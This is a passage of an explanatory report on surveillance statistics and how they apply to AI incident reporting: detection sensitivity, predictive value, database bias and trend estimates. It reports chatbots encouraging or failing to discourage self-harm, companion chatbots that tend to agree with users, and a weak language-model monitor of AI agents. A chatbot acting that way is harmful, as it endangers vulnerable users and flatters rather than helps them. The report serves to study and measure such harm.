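Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied the method to a fox tapeworm that can cause a fatal disease in humans. Sweden, Finland and Norway required owners to treat dogs against it before entry, and needed evidence that the parasite was absent to justify the rule. In 2009, Swedish laboratories tested 305 foxes and found no infection. If 1% of foxes were infected and the test detected about 80% of infected foxes, the sensitivity of that year's survey was

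1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)^305 = 91%

Starting from a 50% probability of infection in the country, one such survey raises the probability of freedom to

0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.91) = 92%

If the parasite has a 14% chance of arriving during the following year, which is roughly what the researchers assumed for Sweden, the probability that the country is infected rises from 8% to 21%. A second negative survey of the same size then raises the probability that the country is free of the parasite to 98%.

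The full calculation used ten years of data from foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and rodents, and gave a 99% probability that Sweden was free of the parasite. But when the researchers lowered the design prevalence in foxes to 0.05%, the probability fell to 54% for Sweden and 35% for Norway. Norway ended below its starting probability of 50%, although nobody had found the parasite there in ten years. At that prevalence, Norway's surveys were too insensitive to offset the assumed yearly risk of introduction.

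The paper appeared in February 2011, the month Sweden first detected the parasite. *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* describes the survey that followed, in which about 0.1% of 2,985 foxes were infected. The model's estimate that fewer than 1% of foxes were infected was correct, but anyone who took the 99% as the probability that Sweden was free of the tapeworm was misled.

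For Nigeria, the tree gave a combined monthly sensitivity of only 5% to 9%. At 7%, infection would go undetected for 23 months with probability 0.93²³, or 19%. Starting from 50%, the probability of freedom is then

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 84%

This is close to the 85% that Nightingale and colleagues calculated for July 2016, when the virus was in fact circulating. Paralysis reports alone gave 75%, and sewage testing alone gave 65%. By August 2020, when the authorities certified that wild polio was gone, the figure was 98%.

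The paper describes both results as consistent with what happened. That is fair, since an 85% probability leaves room for error, but two periods in one country are a weak test. The result also depends on the design prevalence, and a less strict one would have produced high confidence by mid-2015. An earlier model did worse, giving a probability of over 99% that a case would be detected by the end of 2015 if the virus was still circulating.

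### When sources or events are not independent

A second source adds less than the formula implies if it tends to miss the same events as the first. If each source has a sensitivity of 60%, their combined sensitivity is 84% if they are independent and 60% if they miss exactly the same events. With a starting probability of 50%, if neither source reports an event, the probability that it is absent is 86% in the first case and 71% in the second. An analyst can avoid overestimating the combined sensitivity by estimating the share of events missed by source 1 that source 2 would detect. If that share is 20%, the combined sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%.

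In Nigeria, the insurgency could weaken paralysis reporting and sewage sampling in the same places. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two (0.28) and think allowing for it would delay a confident declaration only slightly.

Clustering can make an absence of reports even less informative. Suppose a system detects every event in half of a country and none in the other half, so that p, the probability of detecting an event, is 50% on average. If ten events are scattered at random, the chance of no report is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. If all ten occur in one town that is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of no report is 50%, and it would still be 50% if a hundred events occurred there.

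The Swedish tapeworm turned out to be clustered. *Parasites in the changing world* puts its prevalence in Swedish foxes at 1% or less overall, but in some localities more than half of fox droppings contained eggs. A national sample can easily include few or no foxes from such places. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* describes a search around places where the rodents that carry the parasite live. The search found infected droppings in all four regions studied, including two where nobody had known whether the parasite was present.

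### A background indicator for AI incidents

In the framework of Abraham and colleagues, kinds of AI harm that nobody has reported fall into the first of six phases, "No Evidenced Occurrence". The researchers warn that this label reflects limits in detection and reporting and does not guarantee that no harm has occurred. The comparison of AIID with California's collision reports showed why the warning is needed. The label also does not distinguish harms that have been monitored with a sensitive system from harms that nobody has looked for. Adding the detection probability to the label would show the difference. If each event independently had a 2% chance of being detected, the label would mean "probably no more than 148 events".

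AI reporting channels could also copy the polio programme by tracking harmless background events that should keep occurring. A good background event is common wherever people use the AI system, and reports of it pass through the same people and software as reports of serious harm. Ideally, people report it before anyone knows the cause, as they do with paralysis. The table gives some candidates.

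| Reporting channel | Harmless background event | What it would not test |
|---|---|---|
| Collision reports for driverless cars | Another vehicle bumps into a stationary driverless car | Dangerous driving that ends without a collision |
| User reports to a chatbot's developer | A user complains that the chatbot refused a harmless request | Harm that users do not recognise |
| A developer's automatic monitor | The monitor flags a crime story or chemistry homework | Harm unlike anything the monitor was built to find |
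| Hospital reports on diagnostic software | A doctor notices a wrong suggestion and ignores it | Wrong suggestions that doctors accept |
| A database based on news reports | A delivery robot gets stuck in snow | Harm that never reaches the press |

The bumped car is probably the best of these, because how often a car gets bumped depends mainly on other drivers. Most of the others become rarer as the AI improves. If complaints about refusals fall by half, the chatbot may have got better or the complaint form may have stopped working. Non-polio paralysis doesn't have this problem, because polio vaccination doesn't prevent it.

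A regulator would first have to learn the normal rate from companies whose reporting it has checked. Suppose that stationary driverless cars are bumped twice per million miles. A company that drives five million miles should have about ten bumps to report. The chance of having none is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, so a company that reports none is almost certainly failing to report. After half a million miles, the expected number is one and the chance of none is 37%, so the regulator could not conclude anything yet.

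Regulators could also require every company to file a monthly return, even when it has nothing to report. They should calculate background rates separately for each company, country and language, because a good average can hide a gap like the one in Borno. If a chatbot's developer receives thousands of complaints a month in English and none in Hausa, the absence of serious reports in Hausa is no reason to think Hausa speakers are safe.

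## Predictive value and the cost of false reports

A regulator or developer that receives many reports must work out which are real, and each false one takes time to check. The stroke researchers measured predictive value positive (PVP) by reading hospital charts afterwards. A developer can also predict a monitor's PVP before switching it on, if it knows the monitor's sensitivity, its specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) and the prevalence, π (the share of people or things examined that are real cases).

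An automatic monitor examines every conversation, so its developer can estimate specificity from a sample of harmless ones.

The monitor correctly flags a share of sensitivity × π of everything it examines. It wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Therefore

PVP = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Machine-learning researchers call PVP "precision" and sensitivity "recall".

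### Rare conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The table shows what a monitor with 90% sensitivity would flag. The accuracy figures are assumptions and do not describe OpenAI's system.

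| Assumed specificity | Real cases flagged | False flags | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

When cases are this rare, specificity affects PVP far more than sensitivity does. With a specificity of 99%, a monitor that found every real case would still have a PVP of only 13%.

The results also depend on whether the unit of analysis is a message or a user. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity for single messages has a PVP of 31%. False flags accumulate for each user. If someone sends 50 harmless messages in a week and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

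OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported figures, and that its estimates might change materially. In a footnote, it said it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test with 99.9% specificity would then have a PVP of about 9%, even if it found every patient.

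The post does not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity. Its accuracy figures are for ChatGPT's replies. Automated tests rated 91% of the new model's responses to deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide as compliant with OpenAI's standards. Clinicians who judged responses on mental health topics agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

### Correcting the flagged share

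A monitor's flagged share, p, mixes real cases with false flags:

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the true share:

π = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade other models' output.

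In the example with 99% specificity, the monitor flags 1.13% of users and the correction returns the true 0.15%. But the correction is accurate only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. The next table keeps the flagged share fixed and varies only the specificity the developer assumes.

| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 98.8% | Below zero |
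| 98.9% | 0.04% |
| 99.0% | 0.15% |
| 99.1% | 0.26% |

The correction subtracts a false positive rate of about 1% from a flagged share of 1.13%, so even a small error in the false positive rate is large compared with the difference. An error in sensitivity affects the estimate less. If the developer used a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.17%.

To measure a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, a developer needs about 38,000 conversations that people have confirmed to be harmless. If it has only 1,000 and the monitor flags ten of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The true share could then range from zero to about 0.7%.

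Researchers who apply the correction run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined whether items that language models recommend exist in a given catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 test pairs, and therefore set the corrected share to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of pairs.

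The correction also fails when an insensitive monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case for a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. Its sensitivity was only about 20%, so the absence of flags was almost no evidence of how many defects there were. If a similar checker flagged one case in ten, the true share of defective cases would be roughly 29% to 56%. Missed cases can therefore distort the count of common events more than false flags do.

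The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used similar methods every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company draws a random sample, weighted towards risky and widely seen content, and has a language model label it. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false and the measured share is nearly double the true one.

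Pinterest's internal dashboards normally show the uncorrected figure. As a rule of thumb, the company applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. It estimates the model's error rates by having people check part of the same random sample, because a more convenient test set might be easier or harder to label than real content. When the measured share jumps, staff repeat the labelling and send the items that most affect the figure to experts before accepting that violations have risen.

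Those experts found that most false positives came close to breaking the rules and few were harmless content. The same may be true of chatbot monitors, where a "false" flag could concern a user in serious distress who has no plan to die, or a novelist working on a scene. A developer that records both only as "false" can't tell them apart later.

### What a lower threshold costs

Most monitors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. Buehler and colleagues note that lowering the threshold improves sensitivity and reduces PVP. The invented figures below are for a million users, of whom 1,500 are real cases.

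| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases flagged | False flags | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Medium | 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Low | 97% | 99% | 1,455 | 9,985 | 13% |

Moving from the high to the medium threshold adds 450 real cases and 899 false flags, or about two false flags for each real case. Moving from medium to low adds 105 real cases and 8,986 false flags, or about 86 for each real case. Only about 1% of the flags added in this last step are real, so the overall PVP of 13% makes the step look much better than it is.

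Whether that step is worth taking depends on what happens after a flag. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, finding each additional real case takes about seven hours, which many people would consider worthwhile for someone at risk of suicide. If every flag sent the police to a user's home, 86 people would receive a needless visit for each additional person found. Showing a helpline number is such a small burden that even a very low PVP may be acceptable.

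Buehler and colleagues mention that adding a type of data or using a better detection algorithm can improve both sensitivity and PVP. Suppose a second check, which uses the whole conversation history, keeps 95% of the real cases flagged at the low threshold and rejects 95% of the false flags. That leaves 1,382 real cases and 499 false flags, a PVP of 73%. Together, the two checks find more people than the medium threshold does and produce half as many false flags. But if the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it will reject far fewer false flags.

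### Outbreak alarms in New York City

Some events are so rare that no realistic improvement will produce a high PVP. Buehler and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the PVP of systems for detecting terrorism would stay near zero as long as attacks were extremely unlikely. If one attack occurs in 20 years and a system certain to detect it gives one false alarm every 40 days, the system will give about 183 false alarms and one real one, a PVP of 0.5%. Health departments therefore hoped that such systems would also find ordinary outbreaks.

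New York City's health department started a system of this kind in November 2001. Emergency departments send it daily data on their patients' complaints, and software looks for unusual increases across the city or around particular hospitals and postcodes. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reviewed the alerts for vomiting and diarrhoea up to August 2004.

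The system produced 236 alerts, 98 citywide and 138 local. Of the citywide alerts, 73 came during seasonal outbreaks of norovirus or rotavirus, two common stomach infections. If these all count as correct, the PVP is 74% for citywide alerts and 31% for all alerts. The department did not link any local alert to an outbreak. Over the same period it learned from other sources of 49 outbreaks of stomach illness, and the system had detected none of them.

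Some of the local alerts may have been true. Staff documented only 20 of the 236 investigations in writing, and hospital charts seldom contained enough information about what patients might have been exposed to. A brief investigation that finds no outbreak is weak evidence that there was none. German and colleagues point out that an agency may need to keep records of its investigations to calculate PVP.

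One of the missed outbreaks made 150 schoolchildren ill. Sixty-five went to a single emergency department, which was not part of the system. When the researchers added its data afterwards, the software detected six diarrhoea cases in the school's postcode, compared with an expected 0.2. Staff would probably have ignored that alert, because 24 of the 138 local alerts had involved more excess cases. Analysing age groups separately and combining vomiting with diarrhoea would have produced a stronger signal. But doing so daily would have added 296 alerts a year to the existing 86 or so, which staff already had trouble investigating.

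### What counts as a false report of an AI incident

Laboratory tests can often settle whether a patient has hepatitis, but whether a report of an AI incident is false depends on what the database is supposed to count. Suppose reviewers examine 200 entries and find that 10 involve no AI system, 40 are duplicates, 30 are composite stories about a general pattern, 60 are unproven allegations, and 60 describe separate, confirmed events.

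| Entries treated as false | Entries left | PVP |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 190 | 95% |
| The above and duplicates | 150 | 75% |
| The above and composite stories | 120 | 60% |
| The above and unproven allegations | 60 | 30% |

An entry about ordinary software that a journalist called AI is a false report under any of the usual definitions. An unproven allegation is a correct entry in AIID, which accepts alleged harm, but would be a false report in a count of confirmed harm. Some allegations will never be settled. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty is unavoidable in AI incident reporting, including about cause and the extent of harm. The OECD does not independently verify the articles that AIM's entries are based on. A database can record whether each claim is alleged, disputed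 or confirmed, so that users can choose which entries to count.

Duplicates are easy to overlook because each entry, read alone, describes a real event. Reviewers have to compare entries to find them.

A composite story may concern many real people without describing any one event. For example, one AIID entry in the search by Mengesha and colleagues was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. If only individual cases count as real, that search had a PVP of 50% in AIID (six of 12 matches) and 4% in AIM (three of 77). An analyst who wants to know how widespread the problem is may still learn more from OpenAI's statement than from the individual cases.

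### How accurate automated classifiers are

Researchers have measured the accuracy of some software that sorts AI incidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) used a language model to find AI incidents in a large collection of news articles. In a test on 2,000 articles about AI, the model found 97.2% of those that described an AI risk, and 95.5% of the articles it flagged did describe one. It was less accurate at distinguishing concrete events from general discussion. In a second sample of 2,000 articles, it found 76% of the 193 that described a concrete event, with a PVP of 90%.

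The 90% PVP applies only where concrete events are about as common as in that sample. The published figures imply that the model wrongly accepted about 16 of the 1,807 articles without a concrete event, a specificity of 99.1%. If only 1% of articles described an event and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its PVP would be about 47%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their software grouped articles about the same incident. It produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents, so a count of groups would have been 36% too high even if every article had been relevant. They used a cautious rule that added an article to a group only if it matched every article already there. In an early trial, a looser rule had put more than 260,000 articles into one group.

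Accuracy can also vary greatly between types of incident. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 records into categories of security risk. PVP ranged from 93% for the best categories, including attacks that slip instructions into a model's input, to 13% for weaknesses in the way software stores and searches text as numbers. The researchers corrected their counts for these errors, but some categories still had ten or more possible ranks. They had measured PVP only for records from security databases. For the 342 records from AIAAIC, a public database of AI harms and controversies, they treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

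People also disagree about which entries qualify, and this limits how precisely anyone can measure PVP. When Mengesha and colleagues compared a language model with human reviewers on incidents involving chatbots and self-harm, the average kappa was 0.81 between the model and a person and 0.68 between two people. For injuries involving self-driving cars, the figures were 0.69 and 0.56. Each topic had only three or four reviewers, too few to establish that the model is as good as a person.

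The OECD's description of AIM gives no accuracy figures for its classifiers. A smaller language model first removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify the individual articles, and an event is kept only if its articles support it. This process reduces about 1,000 AI-related events a day to around ten incidents or hazards, although the same description elsewhere gives an average of 30. If the process wrongly accepted 0.5% of unrelated events, about five of the ten daily entries would be false.

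The OECD could measure AIM's PVP by having reviewers check a random sample of its entries. If 160 of 200 met the definition, the PVP would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%.

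## Which events and details go missing

A database that holds only real events can still mislead if the events it misses differ from those it records. VAERS captured a much larger share of Guillain-Barré cases among military men than among civilian men, so its raw reports would have made the pandemic flu vaccine look nearly four times as dangerous for military men. The relevant CDC attribute is representativeness, or how closely reported events match all events in time, place, people affected and type of harm, including its severity.

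### Comparing reported events with all events

To check representativeness, an evaluator needs a sample of all events, for example from a fuller record or a random survey. She sorts the sample and the reports by month, region, age, language or severity and compares the shares. If a group makes up a share a of all events and a share r of reported events, then

sensitivity for the group / overall sensitivity = r/a

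Suppose that chatbot advice harms 1,000 people in a year and a database holds 40 of the cases.

| Victim's language | All events | Reported events | Sensitivity | r/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 (30%) | 36 (90%) | 12% | 3.0 |
| Other | 700 (70%) | 4 (10%) | 0.6% | 0.14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 1 |

An English-speaking victim was 21 times as likely to appear in the database as a victim who did not speak English. The evaluator could discover this without knowing that there were 1,000 events, because r/a requires only the English speakers' share of database records (r) and their share of all events (a). If she drew 200 events at random and 60 involved English speakers, the 95% interval for a would be 24% to 36%, and r/a would be between about 2.5 and 3.8.

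A database with a sensitivity of 4% can be representative. If its 40 cases were a random sample of the 1,000, about 12 would involve English speakers, and the database would describe the victims fairly well. Adding more cases from the same English-language sources would raise its sensitivity but make the description less accurate. The evaluator also has to check each characteristic separately, because reports can closely follow the monthly pattern of all events and still omit a whole country.

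### What AI databases tend to leave out

Nobody has a random sample of all AI harms, so the evidence on AI databases is indirect and comes mostly from studying how entries are added. Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that AIID held in March 2025 (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). They judge that contributors submit a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, almost all from English-language reports.

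A handful of people had each sent hundreds of reports to AIID, and its most prolific submitters were current or former editors, so the interests of a few people can shape the database. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this focus arose because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter told the researchers about having stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when time ran out.

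Sudden harms are more likely to enter a database than slow ones. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be recorded are acute, dramatic ones that affect English-speaking consumers, such as a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. Their example of a harm unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

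The case definition can exclude slow harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, which both define an incident as a single event. A gradual loss of critical thinking has no single event to report. The researchers also expect under-reporting where people have a reason to hide what they did, such as when employees or students use AI without permission. They coded malicious use as a cause in 198 of the incidents and undisclosed or unwelcome use in 80. These counts cannot show which is more common in the world, because reporters are more likely to cover a celebrity deepfake than a secretly generated essay.

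Merging databases doesn't remove a bias they share. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a set of 9,001 incidents, and they still warn that large, English-speaking companies are over-represented. They could compare 1,901 of the incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of those 1,901. The filings would therefore add little to what the press already supplies.

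A merged collection may also depend mostly on one source. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. Its account of how AI harms children therefore largely reflects which news stories AIM's software selects.

### Why a rise in reports can mislead

The expected number of real events that a system reports is

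reports = exposure × harm rate × detection probability

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of conversations, and the harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Suppose that people use a chatbot three times as much as last year, each conversation is half as risky, and the detection probability has doubled because newspapers have taken up the subject. The number of reports changes by a factor of

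3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3

Reports have tripled, although the number of harmful events has risen by only 50% and each conversation has become safer. Reports would also have tripled if use and detection had stayed the same and each conversation had become three times as risky.

The hepatitis reports could show a trend at a steady sensitivity of 20% because a constant detection probability cancels out when an analyst divides one year's reports by another's. At a much lower sensitivity, chance can hide the trend. If a system finds 2% of events and the number of events rises from 1,000 to 1,500, reports rise from about 20 to 30. The standard error of that difference is about √(20 + 30) ≈ 7, so the rise could easily be due to chance. At a sensitivity of 20%, reports would rise from about 200 to 300, with a standard error of about 22, and the trend would be clear.

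A change in the mix of events can also reverse the apparent trend. In the earlier example, the system found 50% of severe events and 5% of mild ones, which gave 230 reports from 400 severe and 600 mild events. Suppose severe events fall to 200 and mild ones rise to 1,600. The system now receives 100 + 80 = 180 reports. Reports have fallen by 22% while events have risen by 80%, although the detection probability for each kind of event has not changed. Analysts can avoid this error by tracking severe and mild events separately.

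Thyroid cancer in South Korea is a well-known example of changing detection. Around 2000, clinics began to offer healthy people cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, which revealed many small tumours that would never have caused symptoms. The rate of diagnosis in 2011 was about 15 times that of 1993, but the death rate hardly changed. If the disease itself had become 15 times as common, deaths should have risen too. Deaths are a useful check because doctors are likely to learn of a fatal cancer with or without screening.

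Publicity may have a similar effect on AI incidents. After a lawsuit blames a chatbot for a suicide, other bereaved families may look through old conversations and reporters may look for similar cases.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm in conversations where US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The reports for 2025 came from the database search described earlier, where 77 AIM matches yielded three individual cases. For 2024, eight AIM matches yielded one.

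To estimate exposure, they combined ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the share of its users who live in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every week of both years. To estimate harm, they multiplied the conversations by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

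| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

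The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the share of conversations that were harmful nearly halved. They call this combination "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each exposure is less harmful. Someone who counted AIM entries would instead conclude that the problem had grown almost tenfold.

The formula for reports can also work backwards. If AIID's individual cases tripled while exposure tripled and the harm rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, the detection probability rose by a factor of

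3/(3 × 0.56) = 1.8

This is close to the invented example of tripled use, halved risk and doubled detection, but it rests on only eight cases. If each case had been equally likely to fall in 2024 or 2025, there would still have been about a 14% chance of at least six falling in 2025. Most of the cases are also suicides or acts of self-harm, which are far rarer than harmful replies and may follow a different trend.

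The boldest assumption is that one company's figures apply to every chatbot. If ChatGPT had about two-thirds of all use in 2025, roughly 8 million of the 12 million conversations took place there and 4 million elsewhere. At a harmful share of 33%, 2.7 million of the ChatGPT conversations were harmful. If the other chatbots had not improved and 60% of their conversations were still harmful, they would add 2.4 million, raising the overall harmful share from 33% to 42%. Even if all 4 million conversations elsewhere had been harmful, the overall share would be 56%, slightly below the 60% of 2024.

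The estimated improvement could therefore be much too large, but its direction is probably right. It would reverse if other chatbots had become much worse and had also handled far more of these conversations than their web traffic suggests. This is most likely to have happened with companion chatbots, which take on a persona and tend to agree with users. Mengesha and colleagues note that the largest such platform, Character.AI, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users and is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. The risk to teenagers could have risen even if the average risk across all users fell.

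OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, and chatbots probably handle ordinary ones better, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are both likely to be too high. If the true failure rate were a tenth of the test rate in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, which is the same proportional increase. The researchers rely on constant errors like this cancelling out when they compare years.

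But the tests measure the share of responses that fail, while the researchers count harmful conversations. If 8% of responses fail independently, a conversation with ten responses has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of containing at least one failure. If 60% fail, a failure is almost certain. The share of such conversations that are harmful would then have fallen from nearly 100% to 57%, a much smaller improvement than from 60% to 8%. Failures tend to cluster within conversations, so the true improvement may lie between the two.

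The 0.15% figure matters much more for exposure than for the harmful share, where it affects both the harmful conversations and the total. OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, and because it is used for both years, the estimated tripling of exposure reflects only the growth in users. In a December 2025 survey that the researchers cite, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. If conversations about suicide also became more common among users, exposure more than tripled.

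Comparing whole years doesn't show changes within them. The same inputs imply that harmful conversations fell from around 650,000 in July 2025 to around 130,000 in December, as OpenAI's newer models replaced the older one. The yearly total rose even though, under the researchers' assumptions, harm had been falling for months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

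They also simulated the uncertainty, assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6% of simulations and "escalating", where both exposure and harm per exposure rise, in 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% were unclassifiable. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the researchers had calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures are too high by the same factor and harm per exposure is unaffected.

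### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

California's mileage reports directly measure exposure for self-driving cars. Nobody records how often people make deepfakes, so as a substitute, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that users had given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Stars work like bookmarks. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools falling out of use.

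The researchers used 296 deepfake incidents from AIID, dated March 2017 to September 2025. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the number of incidents each month from the weighted stars and from worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", used as a proxy for media attention. They looked for lasting changes in the difference between actual and predicted incidents. The raw counts stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and surged in 2023, but this difference shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

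Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both appeared on GitHub in 2023, so they cannot explain a change in March 2022.

GitHub stars are a much weaker measure of exposure than miles driven. A star shows that someone found a program interesting, but not that anyone used it, and people who make deepfakes with a phone app or a commercial voice-cloning service are not counted. If deepfake tool use grows tenfold while stars only double, the calculated harm rate rises fivefold even though each use is as risky as before. The researchers accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

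The adjustment for Google searches may remove part of the real trend. People search for "deepfake" more often when newspapers write about the subject, but also when deepfakes become more common. In the second case, the model treats a real increase in harm as an effect of publicity.

The researchers repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months and with other settings changed, and still found the shift from a low to a high level. The result therefore doesn't depend on how quickly a star's weight decays, but stars could still be the wrong thing to count. The name for the later period also depends on judgement. The full six-phase rules would label it "Endemic Mitigated", but the researchers chose "Endemic Unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduces deepfake risk at a structural level.

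Mengesha and colleagues were more cautious about similar harms. They left deepfake scams unclassified. For voice-cloning fraud, the only denominator they could find was the number of people who might be targeted, which they called rather weak. Scammers do not disclose how many people they call, and failed attempts usually go unreported.

### Missing details in the reports received

To measure how complete records are, the evaluator first decides what counts as missing. A blank counts as missing, and so does "no information". "Not applicable" may be a valid answer, as when a form asks for the date of death of a patient who survived. For each field, the evaluator then divides the number of usable entries by the number of records that should have one.

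Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, measured missing information in the database where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and malfunctions from medical devices. They linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to devices that use AI, and counted both blanks and "no information" as missing.

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, all devices |
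|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter is a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the paper's counts for that field, 509 blanks and 101 entries of "no information", add up to 65% of the reports. Both figures are well above the 43% for all devices.

An analyst who needs several fields will have fewer usable records than any single row suggests. If 32% of reports lack a date and 30% lack an occupation, the share with both fields lies between 38% and 68%, depending on how often the same reports lack both. An evaluator should therefore also publish the share of records that contain every field needed for a given purpose.

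The comparison with other devices is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. A system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 of the 943 reports, and a blood glucose monitor that patients buy for themselves accounts for 275. The gaps may largely reflect how two manufacturers fill in the form and how much their customers tell them. In one case, the maker of the glucose monitor wrote that a user had refused to help investigate the problem.

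These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often a device is used. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, which could mean that the others are safe, that few hospitals use them or that nobody reports their failures. A later review, *From model failure to system harm*, concludes that such reports show that AI devices can be involved in harm but give no reliable estimate of how often.

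A completed field can also be wrong. Two of the 943 reports gave "death" as the type of event. Both concerned users of the glucose monitor, but neither attributed the death to the device. An evaluator who only counted blanks would rate these entries as complete, so the evaluator has to compare the coded fields with the written account.

Some failures cannot be reported properly on a form for single events. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. People can detect the fault only by comparing predictions with outcomes for the whole group.

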